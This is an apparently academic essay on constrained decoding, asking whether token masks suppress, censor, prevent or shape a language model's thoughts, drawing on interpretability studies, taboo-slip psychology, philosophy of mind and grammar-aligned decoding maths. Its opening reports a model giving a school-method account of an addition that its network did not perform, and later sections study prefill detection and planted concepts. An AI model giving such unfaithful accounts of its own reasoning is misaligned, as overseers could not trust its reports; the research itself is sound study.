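Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A written explanation can therefore describe steps that the network didn't take. If a network had recognised in a single pass that 91 is not prime, "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13" might not describe how it did so. In that case, the mask would have removed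 an explanation of the answer, and the thoughts in that explanation might never have occurred.

### Settling on a topic

The rhyme studies look for single words, while *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks for the topic of a reply. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher, also worked on one of the rhyme studies. The main model in the paper is Llama-3.1-70B, which comes as a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct model, trained further to answer as an assistant.

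G. and Lindsey wrote eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. The base and instruct models each answered every prompt fifty times with random sampling. In every domain, the instruct model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did, and it chose fewer different topics overall. G. and Lindsey conclude that the instruct model commits to a topic before it writes its first token.

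Unlike the chatbot in the game of twenty questions, this model mostly gives the same answer each time. Fifty similar answers show a strong disposition to answer that way, but it would take other evidence to show that the model had already stored a choice before writing. A heavily loaded die also lands on six again and again, without any stored choice.

G. and Lindsey's next experiment put the model off its presumed plan. It relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities for the next token are:

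$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy $H$, measured in nats, is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. On its own chat replies, the instruct model had a median entropy of 0.02 nats, so at a typical position it gave one token nearly all the probability. On text from the web, the median was 1.74 nats, about the same as for five or six equally likely tokens.

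For each open prompt, the researchers wrote a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. They took the first few tokens of the model's answer to the specific prompt ("Haggis is") and used them as a prefill after both prompts. The prefill was what the model would have written anyway after the specific prompt, but after the open prompt it usually conflicted with the topic the model would have chosen. They sampled ten replies in each condition and measured the entropy from the 6th token to the 300th. In all eight domains, the instruct model had higher entropy when the prefill followed the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the abstract, the figure and the discussion agree on this direction.) The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a question that the model would otherwise have left open.

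The same paper provides evidence for a simpler explanation than a thwarted plan. A token's surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it beforehand. G. and Lindsey found that entropy tends to rise after a token that is more surprising than expected. They also found a representation of surprise in the activations, and steering the model towards higher surprise raised its entropy. "Haggis" is a surprising start to an answer from a model that nearly always picks another food. That surprise alone could explain the rise in entropy, whether or not the model had stored a topic.

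### Swapping what the model stored

In their last experiment on topics, G. and Lindsey looked for the stored topic itself. They replaced the activations the software had stored for the user's question and left the visible text unchanged.

The researchers told the instruct model that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply. It had to answer the question, examine its answer and finish with a verdict, "prefilled" or "not prefilled". In one set of runs, the model chose its own food and correctly reported no prefill. When the researchers replaced the stored activations for the open question with those for the request to describe haggis, the model wrongly answered "prefilled". They could produce this false alarm in all eight domains, but in only five when they made the swap at the first token of the reply.

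The researchers also ran the swap the other way. Here the reply to the open question began with inserted text about haggis, which the model detected before the swap. They tested the five domains in which the model reliably detected short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99. After they put in the activations for the haggis request, it fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

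The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine that answer. So the model must have read the stored activations at that point. The part of the swap that carried surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict, and the rest had the full effect, so the simpler explanation for the higher entropy doesn't account for this result.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intent, but the swap also replaces the stored question. If that question is about haggis, an answer about pizza doesn't match it and "Haggis is" does, even if the model never intended anything. The experiment shows that the model compares its answer with something it computed while reading the user's words, but it doesn't distinguish a topic the model chose from one the user asked for.

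Another limit is that the activations at the user's tokens are the same in all fifty runs of one prompt. If 45 replies are about pizza and five are about sushi, the difference must come from random sampling. At most, the stored activations contain a strong leaning towards pizza. A better test of intent would swap activations between two open prompts with different wording, each of which usually leads the model to a different food.

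### Words that a model disowns

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating intent from the question by injecting a single concept. Claude models read a sentence and were asked what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply, then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

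To plant the concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the activations for the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model often changed its verdict, accepting "bread" as its own and making up a reason why the word had occurred to it. In the bread example, Claude Opus 4.1 then found its own reason bizarre and backed away from it.

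Lindsey repeated this with fifty pairs of sentences and words. The concept had to match the inserted word, since a random one did not have the same effect. It also had to be injected before the inserted word. When Lindsey injected it while the model was reading the follow-up question, the model still disowned the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. The visible text was the same in every condition, so these results are hard to explain if the model judges only by that text.

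The experiment counts against the view that a model's thoughts are whatever its reply contains. "Bread" was in the reply, but the model treated it as a mistake until Lindsey planted matching activations at an earlier point. This showed that a planted concept can pass for an intention, but not that models form intentions of this kind before they write. The abilities are also unreliable. In a related test, Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept in only about 20% of trials.

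Another of Lindsey's experiments shows more directly that a concept can be present without being written. The model had to copy out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums. The activations on the words of that sentence contained the concept, more strongly than when the model was told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the output even without a mask. But Lindsey measured a single concept, not a claim that could be true or false.

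Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested how well models recognise insertions in less artificial conditions. They used harmless preferences, such as for independent or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model didn't prefer. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With more help from the prompt, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

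Noticing an insertion and resisting it were largely separate, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models. Opus 4.5 sometimes said that the text was not its own and still went along with it, and sometimes returned to its usual preference without noticing the insertion. Recognition depended a good deal on style. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning more often when another model had rephrased it, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their preference. In some long transcripts, Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue a conversation, the models almost never remarked on replaced turns.

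A model may disown a word because it detected a conflict with what it was about to write, or because it detected an odd style. Experiments can distinguish these explanations only if they change the model's activations while keeping the text fixed, as Lindsey's did. A model's return to its usual preference is even weaker evidence of an earlier thought, since a stable disposition would produce the same behaviour.

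### From inserted words to forbidden ones

None of these prefill experiments used a mask, which differs from a prefill in a relevant way. With a prefill, someone else chooses the word, while a masked model still chooses among the words the mask allows. For example, if a mask allows only "haggis" and "sushi", a model that would have written "pizza" still chooses between the two based on its own probabilities.

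The formula for surprise shows how close a particular mask comes to a prefill. The network never sees the mask, so any surprise it registers at a token depends on the probability $p_i$ from before masking. That probability equals the masked probability $p'_i$ times the feasible mass $Z$, which gives

$$-\ln p_i = -\ln p'_i - \ln Z$$

The last term is the surprise that the mask adds. In the 91 example, $Z$ is 0.26, so the mask adds 1.35 nats. This brings the total surprise of "Yes" to a noticeable but mild 1.61 nats, compared with 0.36 for "Let". If a model would begin with "Haggis" once in ten thousand replies, prefilling that word produces 9.2 nats of surprise. A mask could add as much if the tokens it allowed had a combined probability of one in ten thousand, while a mask that forbids a few unlikely tokens adds almost nothing. If the link between surprise and entropy also holds for masks,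 only those with a low feasible mass should disrupt a model the way an off-plan prefill does.

Most format rules also don't restrict the topic. If the model must answer "Think of a food" in JSON with one field for the food, it can still write "pizza" there. It can't add an explanation, but if it had stored a topic, that topic still reaches the reply. A mask that allows only "haggis" and "sushi" is a better candidate for blocking a thought. Even then, the mask would not change the activations at the user's words, so later passes could still read a leaning towards pizza from them while the model wrote about haggis. This doesn't establish whether the leaning would affect the text by another route.

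A topic is less specific than a sentence. Someone who has decided to talk about pizza has not yet decided to say that it comes from Naples, and thousands of other sentences would also fit the topic. A stored topic could remain after the switch from "Let" to "Yes", but the sentence that would have followed "Let" is lost because no later pass computes it.

### Which parts of a masked continuation can come early

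In "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13", the topic is the easiest part to attribute to the model before it writes. The network has just read a question about whether 91 is prime, and its activations almost certainly represent that topic. But this is hardly a thought that the mask suppressed, because the user supplied it and the masked answer is about the same thing.

The answer could also have been present in the network. Dong and colleagues' probes often found an answer before the explanation, and the Dallas experiment shows that a network can reach an answer through an intermediate step in a single pass. The network could have found the numbers 7 and 13 in the same way. On the internal-state view, that would be enough for a thought about the factors, even if the model never wrote "7 times 13". A swap like the one from Texas to California could test for this.

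The model is less likely to hold a target word in advance in this example than in the rhyme. "Rabbit" could be active early because the rhyme required a certain kind of word in a certain place, but nothing in the question about 91 fixes where a "7" should appear. In a reply that starts with "Let", "7" would be the seventh token and "13" the ninth, if each word, number and comma is one token. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes found nothing useful about tokens about that far ahead. But the factors depend on the question more than a random word of prose depends on what came before it, so this result can't rule out that the model holds them early.

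None of these studies found a whole sentence, with its verb, word order and choice of words, in the activations before the model wrote it. The pass that scored "Let" may well have contained something about "me", since the token after next is often readable. Even in the couplet, only the last word was in place at the line break, and the rest of the line changed when the researchers changed that word. The model could therefore have represented the factors of 91 before the mask acted, but it had not yet composed the sentence that would have stated them. So it is too strong to say that a model can have the thought that 91 is 7 times 13 only if it computes those words, though the claim holds for the sentence itself.

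## Suppressing, censoring, preventing and shaping a thought

If the network has already found the factors of 91 when the mask removes "Let", the mask affects those factors differently from the sentence that would have stated them. People often call both effects suppression, but the word fits only some cases. The right word depends on whether the content already existed, whether that content was the reason for the block, and whose rule it was.

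### Four words and three tests

Suppression occurs when a thinker holds back their own thought. A doctor at a dinner party notices early signs of illness in another guest and says nothing. She has the thought but withholds it because of its content, following a rule of her own.

In censorship, an outsider blocks the expression of content that already exists, as when a prison officer blacks out a line in a prisoner's letter. The prisoner had the thought, and the officer reacted to it by applying the prison's rule.

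Prevention stops the content from arising. Suppose someone picks up a pencil to work out whether 91 is prime, but the phone rings and they never go back to the problem. The call came before they had any thought about the factors, so there was no thought to block.

Shaping changes which content arises next. If a teacher asks "Is 91 in the seven times table?" instead of "Is 91 prime?", the pupil will probably get to 7 times 13 without trying 2, 3 and 5 first.

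| | Was the content already there? | Did the block respond to it? | Whose rule was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Yes | Yes | The thinker's |
| Censorship | Yes | Yes | An outsider's |
| Prevention | No | It could respond only to signs that the content was coming | Anyone's, or nobody's |
| Shaping | No, and other content arises instead | Not necessarily | Anyone's, or nobody's |

These definitions are stipulated but stay close to ordinary usage. Prevention and shaping usually go together. When a mask makes a model output "Yes" instead of "Let", it prevents the sentence that would have started with "Let" and shapes whatever follows, because every later forward pass has "Yes" in its input.

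It is often hard to judge whether a block responds to content. One test is to change the content while keeping the wording similar, and then change the wording while keeping the content the same. A censor who objects to the claim that 91 is not prime would stop it in any wording, including a plain "No", but would pass "Let me check, 91 is an odd number". The yes-or-no mask passes "No" and stops any answer that begins with "Let", whatever its content.

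British soldiers in the First World War wrote home under a rule of this kind. They could send a printed postcard with sentences such as "I am quite well", crossing out the ones that didn't apply. If a soldier added anything except the date and his signature, the army destroyed the card. This kept a soldier's low opinion of his general off the card without an officer having to read it, and it would have kept off a harmless recipe too. The rule was censorship in effect, because outsiders imposed it and it kept existing content from getting out. But it wasn't censorship in the full sense, because it applied regardless of what the content was.

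A mask built from a list of choices works like the postcard, except that the soldier could form his opinion without the card. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning anywhere else may need the forbidden words to reach the content at all.

Banning a single word comes closer to censorship in the full sense. In the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line. A developer who banned "rabbit" would be an outsider blocking content that was already present in the model, while still allowing "habit". But even this ban would apply only to particular tokens, so the model could still write "bunny".

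### Slips that nobody heard

Psychologists have tried to detect when people hold back words they never say. Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) used a task that leads people to swap the first sounds of two words. Participants read word pairs silently and said some aloud on cue. The pairs just before a target pair began with the target's opening sounds in the opposite order, which made a swap more likely. A swap would produce something obscene in some targets, such as "tool kits", and something harmless in others, such as "tool carts".

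Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, reports that participants made fewer swaps when the result would have been taboo. They also had a larger galvanic skin response on these trials, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies emotional arousal. According to the review *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, the response was larger even when the participant made no slip.

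Nooteboom and Quené (2008) take this to show that the taboo words were present in inner speech before the speaker edited them out. If so, the experiment is a clear case of suppression, since the speaker alone stopped a phrase that was already there, and did so because it was obscene.

The skin response alone doesn't establish that participants formed the taboo phrase, because they might have noticed the rude possibility in "tool kits" as they would notice a pun, without ever being about to say it. The lower number of taboo slips is better evidence of holding back, but general caution after noticing the pun could also explain it. Together, the two findings make a reasonable but not conclusive case that participants formed the phrase.

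Later studies also mostly found fewer taboo slips, but they had very few slips to count. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, tested 32 students on German word pairs. With 152 opportunities of each kind, the average student made 1.38 neutral slips and 0.65 taboo ones. They also recorded the students' brain waves and found a larger negative wave at one electrode over the front of the head when a taboo slip was possible. They interpret this as a stronger conflict between two speech plans, but the difference between the conditions was not significant across all the electrodes they analysed.

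*Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* (Robert, Weiblen and colleagues, 2024) found fewer taboo than neutral slips both in 19 people with Tourette syndrome and in 23 people without it. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023) found no significant difference, but its 55 participants made only 37 slips, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

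Researchers also disagree about how speakers catch a slip, and the answer affects whether the block responds to content. Roelofs argues that speakers process a planned word with the same comprehension system they use for other people's speech, and that a monitor compares the word this system recognises with the one the speaker selected. On this account, the block depends on which word is coming.

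The rival account, by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz, assumes a much simpler monitor, which measures only how close the two most active words or sounds are in activation and rejects the response when they are too close. It could stop a slip without registering what the slip meant, much as someone can hear that two people are talking at once without following either. Such a monitor would catch more taboo slips only if taboo words produced more of this conflict, which is how Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues explain their result.

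Thieffry and colleagues point out that children learn which words are taboo from carers and other authorities. It is still natural to call an adult's restraint in the laboratory her own, since no parent is there to enforce it. A rule that comes from outside can therefore become the thinker's own, which matters for models trained under a mask.

Thieffry and colleagues compare the editing of taboo slips to the later of two censorships in Freud's theory of the mind. This later censorship works close to the point of speech, while the earlier one, repression, keeps material from getting near it. A token mask works later than either, after the network has finished its computation for that token.

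### The counterpart of a skin response

In the slips experiment, the participant's skin response was a sign of the obscene phrase even when the participant said only the innocent one. The equivalent in a model would be a trace of the forbidden content in its activations when its output contained only permitted words.

Researchers could let Claude 3.5 Haiku write "His hunger was like a starving", ban "rabbit", and check whether the rabbit features stay active in the passes after the ban. They would need a comparison, as Motley and colleagues had with their neutral slips. A good one would be a word that was just as probable at the position where it was banned, but that the model had not planned earlier. The feasible mass would be the same in both conditions, so the surprise of having to write something else couldn't explain a difference between them.

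The lower number of taboo slips has no counterpart under a mask, because participants stopped the phrase themselves, while a mask blocks "rabbit" without any help from the network. To find suppression in a model, researchers would have to look for a network that represents some content and, because of it, lowers the scores of the matching words. They could do this without a mask. In Lindsey's aquarium experiment, the concept was present while Claude Opus 4.1 copied an unrelated sentence, and it had faded by the last layer. The network may have suppressed the concept, or the concept may have faded because it wasn't needed for the copying task.

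### Editing before or after awareness

Even if the participants formed the obscene phrase, it is unclear whether they were ever aware of it. They might have been aware of it for an instant and then forgotten, or edited it out before becoming aware of it. The philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that there may be no fact about which of these happened.

In one of their examples, a visual illusion, a red spot flashes and a moment later a green spot flashes beside it. People report a single spot that moves across and changes colour on the way, even though the green spot had not yet appeared when the colour seemed to change. On one explanation, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call Stalinesque after show trials with scripted evidence, the brain holds back the experience until it has filled in the movement. On the other, which they call Orwellian, people first experience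 two separate flashes, and the brain then immediately rewrites the memory, as the Ministry of Truth rewrites old newspapers in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Supporters of the two explanations could agree about every event in the brain and everything the person reports, and disagree only about whether the editing came before or after the experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne think this disagreement would make sense only if there were a place in the brain where everything comes together for consciousness, which they call the Cartesian Theater. In their Multiple Drafts model, the brain registers different contents at different times and places, and there is no single point that content must reach to become conscious.

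*Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, Dennett and Kinsbourne's (1992) reply to critics, adds that even people who explicitly reject the idea of such a centre are often drawn to it. A defender of the centre could answer that a difference may be real even if no one can detect it. This objection is fair, because the argument infers what is the case from what observers could find out.

At first sight, the problem doesn't arise for a language model, because the forward pass always ends before the mask has any effect. This is true of the computation whether or not the model is aware of anything.

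The order doesn't settle which of the network's states is the thought. A probe might find 7 and 13 in the middle layers but not in the last ones. Researchers could describe exactly how the information changed from layer to layer and still disagree about at which layer the model had the thought. Looking for that layer would mean looking for a Cartesian Theater inside the network. It is better to ask what the information did, for example whether it changed the scores of "Yes" and "No".

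The order of the software's steps also varies. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) describes the standard loop, in which the software works out the mask from the text so far, before the network computes its scores. The paper's own engine, DOMINO, has an optional mode called opportunistic masking, in which the software first chooses a token without a mask and the parser checks whether it is legal. The software works out the full mask and chooses again only if the parser rejects the token.

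In the 91 example, opportunistic masking with random sampling would first choose "Let" in seven replies out of ten and then discard it. With the standard mask, "Let" is never eligible. It might seem that the model got further towards expressing its thought in the first case, but the two methods give every permitted token the same probability. A permitted token $i$ can come up on the first draw, with probability $p_i$. It can also come up on the second draw, after a forbidden token has come up first, which happens with probability $1 - Z$:

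$$p_i + (1 - Z)\,\frac{p_i}{Z} = \frac{p_i}{Z}$$

For "Yes", this is 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.77, the same as before. The network also runs the same pass either way. A log of the software's steps would show whether "Let" had been chosen and then discarded, so there is a fact of the matter, unlike in Dennett and Kinsbourne's example. But it is a fact about an engineering shortcut, and it would be odd if the model had suppressed thoughts under one setting and not the other.

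### A mask that never has to act

Suppose a developer uses a mask that permits only "Yes" and "No", but the model was trained so much on short answers that it would have written one of them anyway. The mask then doesn't change the output.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar arrangement in 1969 to argue against the principle of alternate possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* explains both the principle and his example.

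In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to perform some action. Black waits until Jones is about to decide and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is as responsible as he would have been without Black. An ordinary threat would not have made this point because, as the handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explains, a person under threat can still defy it and suffer serious consequences, and so could have done otherwise.

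Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but part of his reasoning applies here. In his example, Black's presence doesn't explain what Jones did, because Jones would have done the same without him. Likewise, a mask that rejected nothing doesn't explain the model's reply. The mask didn't suppress, censor, prevent or shape any content.

Opportunistic masking is closer to Black, since the software intervenes only after the model makes an illegal choice. A standard mask is more like John Locke's example of a locked room, where a man happily stays to talk without knowing that he couldn't leave.

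The "flicker of freedom" reply to Frankfurt depends on this difference. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets it out, Black has to detect an earlier sign that Jones is about to decide differently. Jones could have avoided producing that sign, so he had a small alternative. With opportunistic masking, the corresponding sign would be the illegal token that the software first chooses, while a standard mask doesn't need a sign. But the two methods produce the same replies with the same probabilities, so the flicker can't make much difference to what the model thought.

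A mask that changes nothing in one reply may change the next, so a single reply can't show that it never has an effect. Suppose tokens are sampled randomly and the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.999 at every step. The chance that the mask changes nothing in a 200-token reply is then $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%, so almost one reply in five would contain at least one token that the model would not otherwise have written at that point.

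Beurer-Kellner and colleagues try to keep such changes to a minimum. In their terms, a mask intervenes when it rejects a token that the software would otherwise have chosen, and a method is minimally invasive if it can still produce every valid output that the model could have produced without it. Many simpler methods fail this standard because tokens don't always match the units of the grammar. For example, the model's most likely next token may contain both a space and a quotation mark. A simpler mask may forbid that token because it covers two units of the grammar, even though the resulting text would be valid JSON.

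The effects can be large. On school-level maths problems with answers in JSON, the open model Mistral 7B got 41.5% right without a mask and 41.8% with DOMINO at its most permissive setting. When the researchers restricted DOMINO so that it missed many of these combined tokens, the score fell to 30.8%. Under similar restrictions, Llama-2 13B couldn't write a list with more than one object. These masks shaped the replies by accident, since no one meant to forbid the text the models would otherwise have written.

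However, minimal invasiveness protects only valid outputs. A yes-or-no grammar does not allow "Let me check, 91 is 7 times 13", so a minimally invasive engine can block that sentence every time. DOMINO removes the accidental interference but keeps the intended restriction.

Counting the idle mask as part of the agent doesn't change the conclusion about thoughts, because the mask still blocked no content. It changes only the agent's abilities. The network alone could have begun with "Let", but the network and mask together could not, so the combined agent lacks a disposition that the network has.

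When a mask is idle, the case against counting it as part of what thought the reply seems stronger than the case for. Removing it would leave every word unchanged, and it is hard to see why something that contributed nothing to a reply should be part of what thought it. The best reason to count it is that users deal only with the combined system, which behaves in one consistent way, and have no reason to care which component is responsible.

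### A mask that the model switches on

Serving software can also let a model write anything until it writes a particular token, such as one that opens a tool call. The software then enforces a grammar until the call ends. When a model opens a flight search this way, its own output triggers a rule that the developer set.

This only slightly resembles Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, because he asked for the ropes knowing what they would do. A network reads only text, so unless the prompt describes the mask or the model was trained with the mask in place, its probability of writing the opening token must be the same whatever the mask later blocks.

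Researchers could test for something closer to Ulysses by telling a model what the mask will forbid, varying the description, and seeing whether the model opens the call more or less often. If it avoided the call when the mask would stop it from raising a concern, that would be some evidence it was responding to the restriction. It would not show that the model had adopted the rule as its own, since people also avoid rules they merely dislike.

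Suppose that, halfway through the call, the activations encode that the user's dates look wrong, but the schema has no field for comments. If the mask counts as an outsider, this is censorship in effect, because the developer's rule blocks existing content without responding to it. The mask may only delay the remark, since it ends with the call and later passes can still use the stored activations, so the model may raise the problem in its next sentence. But if the search result leads the model to write about something else, it might never raise the problem.

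If the mask counted as part of the agent, this would be something like suppression, since the agent would both start the restriction and carry it out. It would still be an unusual kind, because the mask would block the comment regardless of its content. A monk keeping a vow of silence does something comparable, since he follows his own rule and it applies to everything he might say, even "pass the salt."

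The strongest argument for counting the mask as part of the model is that the network's output switches it on and off, as a person's decisions control the tools they use. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the memory of a man with Alzheimer's disease if he always carries it and relies on it without hesitation. A mask that the network can switch on at any time might seem to be part of the model in the same way.

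But the man wrote the entries in his notebook and can read them and cross them out, whereas the model in this example did not write the grammar, doesn't see it, and can't change it during a call. It can only start the restriction and finish the call. The argument would be much stronger for a model that wrote its own schema and then ran itself under it, because it would have produced both the rule and the trigger.

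### A model trained with the mask in place

If a model trains under a mask, the restriction can become part of the network. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained three Llama models of one to eight billion weights this way. One task was to translate English sentences into glosses, the written labels for the signs of a sign language. The grammar restricted the output to a set of 16,120 glosses.

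On one test sentence, the untrained model gave the first token "THE" a probability of 0.82. The mask allowed "THE" because some permitted glosses begin with those letters, but it then allowed only the rest of one of those glosses. The model therefore wrote "THEREFORE-DESC", using tokens to which it gave probabilities near zero. This happened twice in the sentence.

The mask forced the word "therefore" into that output, much as a prefill would have done, so masks can add content to a reply as well as keep content out. The word was not a thought that the model had and expressed. Judging by the probabilities, the model had almost no tendency to write it, and the developers didn't ask for it either.

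During training, the software generated four candidate outputs for each input, all with the mask applied. A frozen copy of the original model scored each candidate on how probable it was given the input and how well the input could be recovered from it. Training then made the higher-scoring candidates more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This process didn't require people to supply correct answers.

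Tuccio and colleagues used the mask only to generate the candidates. They used the model's unmasked probabilities for the scoring and the training updates. Masked probabilities would have hidden the problem, because if only one token is legal after "THERE", its masked probability is 1, however unlikely it was before masking. The unmasked probabilities show how strongly the model favoured other tokens.

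The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained ones under the same mask and greedy decoding. On the example sentence, the trained model avoided "THEREFORE-DESC" and scored 80 on a standard measure of translation quality, up from 57.

Training of this kind is mainly shaping. It changes the network before the conversation begins, so that different continuations become likely. If a trained model no longer tends towards a forbidden continuation, the mask has nothing to censor at that point in the reply.

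The trained model could also be like the participants in the slips experiment, who seem to have formed the obscene phrase and stopped it. Training might leave the old content in the middle layers and change the later layers so that they give it a lower score. The rewards in GrammarRL depend only on the candidates' text, so they can't directly favour either outcome. The translation scores can't be used to tell which one occurred, so researchers would have to compare the activations before and after training.

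If researchers found the old content still active and the network lowering its score in response, the model would meet the definition of suppression, provided that the rule counts as its own. The rule could count as the model's own even though the developers chose the grammar, because training also produced the model's disposition to write "Let", along with every other disposition it has. If a restraint can't belong to a model because it came from training, then neither can the thought it restrains. The taboos people learn as children are similar, although an adult can come to reject a taboo, and it is unclear whether a model could reject its rule without further training.

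The trained models still ran with the mask on. Whatever it still blocks is the agent's own doing if the mask is part of the agent, and the developer's if it is not, even though the network has adapted to the mask. The restraint that training put into the weights is part of the network either way.

The case for counting the mask is stronger here than for an idle mask or one with a trigger, because the network and the grammar fit each other. Tuccio and colleagues note that a new grammar would require new training, much as a musician's technique can depend on one instrument. But the better the training works, the less the mask has to do. A perfectly adapted network would produce only valid text by itself, so its mask, like Black, would never have to intervene.

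## How masking changes what the model is likely to say

Most language models assign some probability to text that their grammar forbids, so the mask changes what they are likely to write. Researchers can measure this change because a model assigns a probability to every text it might write.

The change looks mild at a single step. In the 91 example, the mask removes "Let", but "Yes" is still about 3.3 times as likely as "No". Over a longer reply, however, masking can make the most likely text one that the model would almost never write without the mask.

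### A wrong turning that the mask allows

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has to complete a line of code computing the rank of a matrix, using version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. Without a mask, the model writes `matrix_rank` with a probability of 57.44% and `linalg.matrix_rank` with 19.21%. These are the old and new names for the same operation, and version 2.0 accepts only the new one. If a mask allows only names that exist in that version, the new name should become the most likely. Instead, the probability of `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself, rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

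The model goes wrong at the first token. It gives "matrix" a probability of 60.46%, and the mask allows it because `matrix_power` is a real name that starts the same way. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removes it, leaving "power" as the most likely token. The software can't go back and choose a different first token. The same problem occurred when the sign-language model wrote "THEREFORE-DESC" after the mask allowed "THE".

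### Two formulas

Let $y$ be a complete reply that the rule permits, and let $Z_t$ be the feasible mass at step $t$ on the way to it. At each step the mask divides the probability of the chosen token by $Z_t$, so the probability of the whole reply under masking is

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y \mid x) = \prod_t \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

The alternative is to take the model's own probabilities for whole replies, drop the forbidden replies and rescale the rest. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, proposed this as the distribution that constrained decoding should aim for. With $L$ for the set of permitted replies:

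$$P_{\text{exact}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in L} P(y' \mid x)}$$

Both formulas start from $P(y \mid x)$ but divide it by different quantities. The exact restriction divides the probability of every permitted reply by the same number, so a reply that was 96 times as likely as another stays 96 times as likely. Masking divides each reply's probability by that reply's own product of feasible masses. If the mask removed nearly all the probability at some point in the reply, this product is tiny, and dividing by it greatly raises the reply's probability. After "matrix_" the feasible mass was at most 0.0041, which alone multiplies the probability of `matrix_power` by more than 240.

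*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through an example, adapted from Park and colleagues, that is small enough to check by hand. A model writes strings of five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar permits 17 of these strings: all 16 that begin with 1, and only 00000 among those that begin with 0.

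| Permitted string | Without a mask | Product of feasible masses | Under masking | Exact restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each string that begins with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

Both digits are legal at the first step, so the masked model begins with 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask removes the digit 1 at each of the four remaining steps, so the model has to write 00000. Without the mask, the model is equally likely to write any of the 17 strings, but masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as any other.

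Park and colleagues saw this in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, about 90% of its unconstrained replies ended in 1. Under the five-digit grammar only 30% did, because the model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then gave it no way to end in 1.

### The chance of still ending well

To get the exact distribution one token at a time, the software would have to know how likely each permitted token is to lead to a permitted reply. Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the model, continuing freely from the text $x$, ends with a reply that the rule allows. The correct probability for the next token $i$ is then

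$$P_{\text{exact}}(i \mid x) = p_i \, \frac{h(x, i)}{h(x)}$$

This is an example of the Doob transform, which conditions a random process on a later event. In the digits example, $h$ is 1 after a 1 and 1/16 after a 0, because after a 0 the model would have to write four more zeros by chance. At the start, $h$ is 17/32, so the formula gives the digit 0 a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 ÷ 17/32, which is 1/17.

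Ordinary masking in effect sets $h$ to 1 for every permitted token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only if $h$ is the same for all the tokens permitted there. In one of its examples, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "b" 40% of the time but then writes the required "a" only once in a hundred times. Masking produces "ba" in 40% of outputs, while the correct figure is 6.25%.

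Computing $h$ means adding up the probabilities of all the ways a text could continue. A program can't shorten this sum by treating texts alike when they have reached the same point in the grammar, because the network's last token can depend on every earlier one. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for general grammars, computing $h$ is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient method, even when the model draws each token independently of the others.

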